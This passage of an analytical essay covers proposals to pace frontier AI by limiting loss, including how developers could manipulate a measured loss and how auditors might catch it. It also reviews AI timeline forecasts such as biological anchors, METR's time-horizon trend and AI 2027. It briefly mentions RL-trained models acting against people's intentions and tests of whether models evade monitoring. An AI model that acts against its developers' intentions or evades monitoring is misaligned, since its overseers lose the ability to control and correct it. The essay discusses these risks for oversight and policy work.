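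A limit on loss would solve part of the problem with compute thresholds, because a more efficient pretraining recipe lowers the loss as well as the compute. Developers could no longer stay under the limit just by improving their methods. This is why a METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase considers loss a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

Developers would first need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If one tokenizer produced 30% more tokens from the same code, a loss of 0.90 would become 0.69 with no change in how well the model predicts the code. That would move a model about as good as GPT-4o into the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token would fix this, and OpenAI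 employees replied that such adjustments were not hard. Developers would also need test text that none of them had trained on.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measurements but gave three objections to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss doesn't capture gains from RL, so a loss limit could stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), is that a developer could cheat at almost no cost by changing its training so that the measured loss got worse without making the model weaker. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate manipulation would be easy but thinks most other measures would be even easier to manipulate. Auditors could look for manipulation by comparing the loss on several kinds of text and inspecting the training recipe, but this would require much more access than checking a single number.

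The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of RL training environments, and Kaplan says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A law that counted only pretraining FLOP would create the same incentive to use more RL. The EU and California reduce that incentive by also counting compute used after pretraining, but a unit of RL compute can still add far more capability than a unit of pretraining compute.

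The first and third objections apply to a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki had also called for other measurements. Kaplan suggests three: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal adds that Kaplan wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because some of the most capable models are never released. Companies could combine these measurements with the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

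Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objects to any limit that applies only to finished models. Stein-Perlman argues that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while they waited, so they could advance very quickly once the limit was lifted, and that a rival that stole the algorithms could ignore the limit. Stein-Perlman prefers limits on the total compute companies can use, or mandatory delays before deployment. A compute cap would slow research as well as training, but it would have to tighten as methods improved. If efficiency tripled each year, a company with fixed compute could do each year what would have taken three times as much compute the year before.

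## Timelines built on extrapolation: what was forecast and what happened

Forecasters use the same arithmetic to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. They project how much compute developers will have for training and multiply it by expected gains in efficiency. The result is effective compute, the amount of compute a training recipe from the starting year would need to match a later model. They then estimate how much effective compute a given ability requires and find the year the projection reaches that amount.

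Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post about an influential early forecast, cites Epoch AI's estimates that each year training compute grows 3.6-fold and methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows about 10.7-fold a year, or 13,000-fold in four years. The four-year figure would be above 200,000 if efficiency instead grew sixfold a year, as estimated in the previous section.

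Earlier cases put each step of this calculation under strain:

| Step | What it assumes | Case that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Project compute | Training budgets grow steadily | OpenAI's apparent two-year delay in scaling up pretraining |
| Multiply by efficiency | A better recipe is worth the same factor at every scale | The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM |
| Treat all compute alike | A FLOP has the same value wherever a developer spends it | Chinchilla's better use of Gopher's budget; the large gains from a little RL |
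| Map to capability | One number determines what a model can do | GPT-4o and o3, with equal loss and very different scores |

Effective compute also depends on how capability is measured. As *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) points out, a forecaster must decide what counts as equal performance before calling a recipe three times as efficient. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the update, now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index on its website by default instead of effective compute. It does so partly because it finds the idea of a single compute figure that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

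### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It became known as biological anchors because it started from the brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs and how much training a similarly powerful neural network would need with 2020 methods. She then lowered that requirement each year to allow for better algorithms, and projected when a developer could afford it. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra called that date a proxy and said that transformative AI could come earlier or later.

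The training requirement was a weighted average of several guesses. Some depended on whether the AI had to learn from tasks that last seconds, hours or years. The highest counted all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. Epoch AI lists the resulting median year as 2052.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. Her most important reason was that she now thought the ability to automate most AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI could speed up everything else.

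Cotra had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain, so Chinchilla's rule that models need more text per parameter raised her estimate of the training compute required and pushed her forecast later. Yet developers could use the same rule to get a better model from a given budget, which ought to bring advanced AI closer. Critics saw this conflict as a sign that her method relied too heavily on the comparison with the brain.

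It is too early to check the forecast date, but we can compare the forecast's inputs with data. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 extension of the forecast, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold growth. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that gap came from efficiency, which improved by 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Faster-than-expected growth in compute accounted for most of the rest.

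Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a 2020 study of six image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. That is about 1.7-fold a year, well below threefold, and she lowered it further because she doubted that progress on narrow tasks would carry over to transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten suggests that easy benchmarks understate progress because researchers have already found most of the simple improvements.

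The forecast had to cover roughly twelve orders of magnitude, so small errors in the growth rate could shift its date by years. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would take about 22 years to cover that range, while 10.7-fold would take about 12. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. Reasoning models are the closest thing to a new paradigm since 2020, and Epoch AI estimated that they improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. That is one order of magnitude out of twelve, or about a year of growth in effective compute. The gain was large enough to invalidate some forecasts of benchmark scores, but too small to invalidate this one.

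Two other criticisms have held up better. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges that change over time. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as forecasters' median at the time of Astral Codex Ten's review.

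### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu at Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which starts from a scaling law for loss in order to avoid comparisons with the brain. Reducible loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the true statistics of human text, so it determines how quickly an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. If the judge cannot tell them apart over the length of a scientific paper, the model should be able to write one as well as a scientist can.

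On human text, each token gives the ideal judge evidence equal, on average, to the reducible loss. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes evidence of ln 10, or about 2.3, so:

tokens needed ≈ 2.3 / (L - E)

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of 0.156, and the judge needs about 15 tokens. Raising that to 1,500 tokens would require cutting the reducible loss by a factor of 100, which takes about 10^35 FLOP at the formula's exponent of 0.178.

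The method needs an estimate of how much worse human judges do than the ideal judge. If people need ten times as much text as the ideal judge, the required compute falls by a factor of about 400,000. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that makes the forecast date more than five years earlier. The floor E is an equally serious problem, because the method treats it as the true unpredictability of human text. E is 1.69 in the original Chinchilla fit and 1.82 in the corrected one, a difference nearly as large as Chinchilla's entire reducible loss.

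With default settings, Epoch AI's interactive version of the forecast gave a median date in the 2030s, so it is too early to tell whether that date is right. Barnett and Besiroglu presented the compute requirement as an upper bound, since a model might do a task well without imitating human writing perfectly.

The bound now looks very loose. The OpenAI base model behind the company's first groundbreaking mathematical results had a loss of 0.76 on code. If the floor for that code is 0.5, an ideal judge would need about nine tokens to reach odds of 10 to 1. With a floor of 0.7, it would need fewer than 40. RL and long reasoning made the finished model useful on tasks thousands of times longer than that. A forecaster who read the bound as a best estimate would have expected such abilities far too late, even with a perfect scaling law and compute projection.

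### METR's time-horizon trend

METR measured task length directly instead of deriving it from loss. It timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took them between one second and 16 hours, and tested which of those tasks AI models could complete. In March 2025 it reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. Someone who extends this trend assumes that the combined effect of compute and efficiency will continue, without estimating either separately.

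At seven months per doubling, the horizon would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, instead found a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. After 20 months, the original trend's forecast was too low by nearly a factor of four.

METR had warned in 2025 that progress might already have sped up. That August, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, while its estimate for the whole period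 stayed at about 196 days.

One model's result can also mislead forecasters. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the benchmark had few tasks long enough to test the model. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, although METR had changed its tasks again by then.

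The trend is less useful for predicting when AI will be able to do a given job. METR's new results also included tasks that require judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

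*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time-horizon estimates with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from models' capability scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap may be smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, about a tenth of METR's figure. Both comparisons suggest that forecasters who treat METR's horizon as a measure of ordinary research work will expect automation too early.

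If the gap stays constant at a factor of 33, it delays a forecast by only about 18 months, at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam argues, however, that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. In that case, a forecaster would need a separate growth rate for real work.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

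Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The forecast behind it extrapolated time horizons, assumed their growth would speed up, and added a feedback loop in which AI accelerates AI research.

By the time *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028, and some of his colleagues expected the early 2030s. The team did not present 2027 as its median. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post whose author worked on the scenario, suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for fast progress.

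Progress has been somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario on most of the measures its forecasters track. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later note in the same post raised that to 75%. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%.

Kokotajlo's personal forecast moved later and then earlier again. At the end of 2025, his median for the "automated coder", the point at which a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, was late 2029. In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed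 him. At a four-month doubling time, lowering that requirement brings the date forward by about six months even if models improve no faster.

The difficulty of choosing such a requirement led the AI Futures Project to rely more on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo assumed a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder:

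months = 5 × log₂((20 - 1)/(2 - 1)) ≈ 21

That gives a date of spring 2028. The date depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody can measure well. Anthropic employees surveyed reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would push it back to spring 2030.

In November the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance. If nobody deliberately slows development, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather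 rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human ones and no AI. Their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

Less than three months earlier, the group had found that AI's contribution to software research was further behind the scenario than the other measures it tracked. The reversal comes more from new evidence about one company than from a trend outsiders can follow. Much of that evidence is redacted, and METR's own range for the speed-up is wide. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and could not determine why their model had been wrong. For that reason, and because most of the methods start from the same recent speed-up, the new dates deserve less confidence than the agreement among the methods suggests.

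### Where the errors were

| Forecast | Date or rate | Inputs or trend | Mapping to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Median of 2052; Cotra's own median about 2040 by 2022 | Too slow, mainly on efficiency | Untested; Cotra lowered the bar in 2022 |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | Median in the 2030s | Date still open | Required far too low a loss |
| METR's trend, March 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Too slow; now about 3.6 months | Too optimistic if read as ordinary work |
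| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Coding automated and superintelligence reached in 2027 | Too fast; by August 2026, actual progress was at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace | Depends on uncertain estimates of AI's effect on research |

The longer-range forecasts tended to give dates that were too late. Errors in the mapping went in both directions, so better data on compute and efficiency would not have been enough to correct them. A forecaster in 2025 who used the seven-month trend and treated a benchmark hour as an hour of real work would have made one error in each direction, and the two could have cancelled out to give a reasonable date.

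### Are trends across recipes more reliable than scaling laws?

Many forecasters expect a trend that spans many architectures and training methods to last longer than any single scaling law, because researchers keep finding new methods when old ones stop producing gains. Time horizons kept growing between 2019 and 2025 while developers replaced Kaplan's rule with Chinchilla's, adopted mixture-of-experts and added large-scale RL. Astral Codex Ten counts only two clear changes of pace in the history of AI, one in the growth of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, and both made progress faster.

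Predictions that the recent pace would soon slow have not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January revision, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

The opposing view is that these trends were steady because compute grew steadily. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that 88% of the gains in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the transformer and Chinchilla's rule, two changes that help more at larger scale. They argue that progress may depend on such rare breakthroughs, and criticize forecasts, including *AI 2027*, that assume smooth gains in efficiency at any level of compute. A limit on compute could also stop researchers from finding the next breakthrough,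 because its advantage might not show up in small experiments.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into a model. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is efficiency A times training compute C. Efficiency improves with the compute X that researchers use for experiments, and ideas become harder to find as A rises:

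Y = F(AC), with dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β)X^λ

If X grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Because time horizons and compute had both grown exponentially, Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one rate halves the other.

The researchers tested the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training recipe but differ in compute. A common slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon within each family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for over-training. However, they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

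OpenAI's projections, as reported in 2025, had its compute growth slowing from about 2028. Under the model, that slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and the same horizon at 80% reliability by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

The derivation assumed that time horizons grow at a constant rate, but their doubling time has since roughly halved. If the proportional rule still held, the growth rate of compute should have nearly doubled too. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic. RL may have changed the relationship between compute and time horizon at other companies too. The rule could still describe what happens when compute growth slows, but nobody has observed a slowdown that would test it.

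AI-driven research is the main reason to expect that progress could continue, or speed up, without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming in their model that only compute limits the discovery of better methods. If AI can do the work of many researchers, labor could matter too, and its growth would no longer be limited by how fast companies can hire.

The size of this effect is in dispute. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), Greenblatt estimated that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress by only 15% to 20%. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labor, researchers also need compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November is for overall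 progress, so it is far larger than Greenblatt's 15% to 20%.

A burst of progress can also come from a temporary jump in compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered such a jump and chance the two most plausible explanations for why Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to deliver six months of progress in two on the company's own index. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model, and a developer cannot increase model size that quickly with every release. Todd also calculated that AI assistance was still too weak in the spring to explain the jump in progress. Later evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI assistance played a bigger role by the autumn, but it does not show that the assistance would be as useful with less compute for experiments.

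The outcome matters more for forecasts of the 2030s than for the next two years. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, roughly six times the 27-hour time horizon of public models. At the current doubling time, models would reach a one-month horizon around September 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections. Even if the growth rate halved immediately, they would reach it by mid-2028, five years earlier than in Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown forecast.
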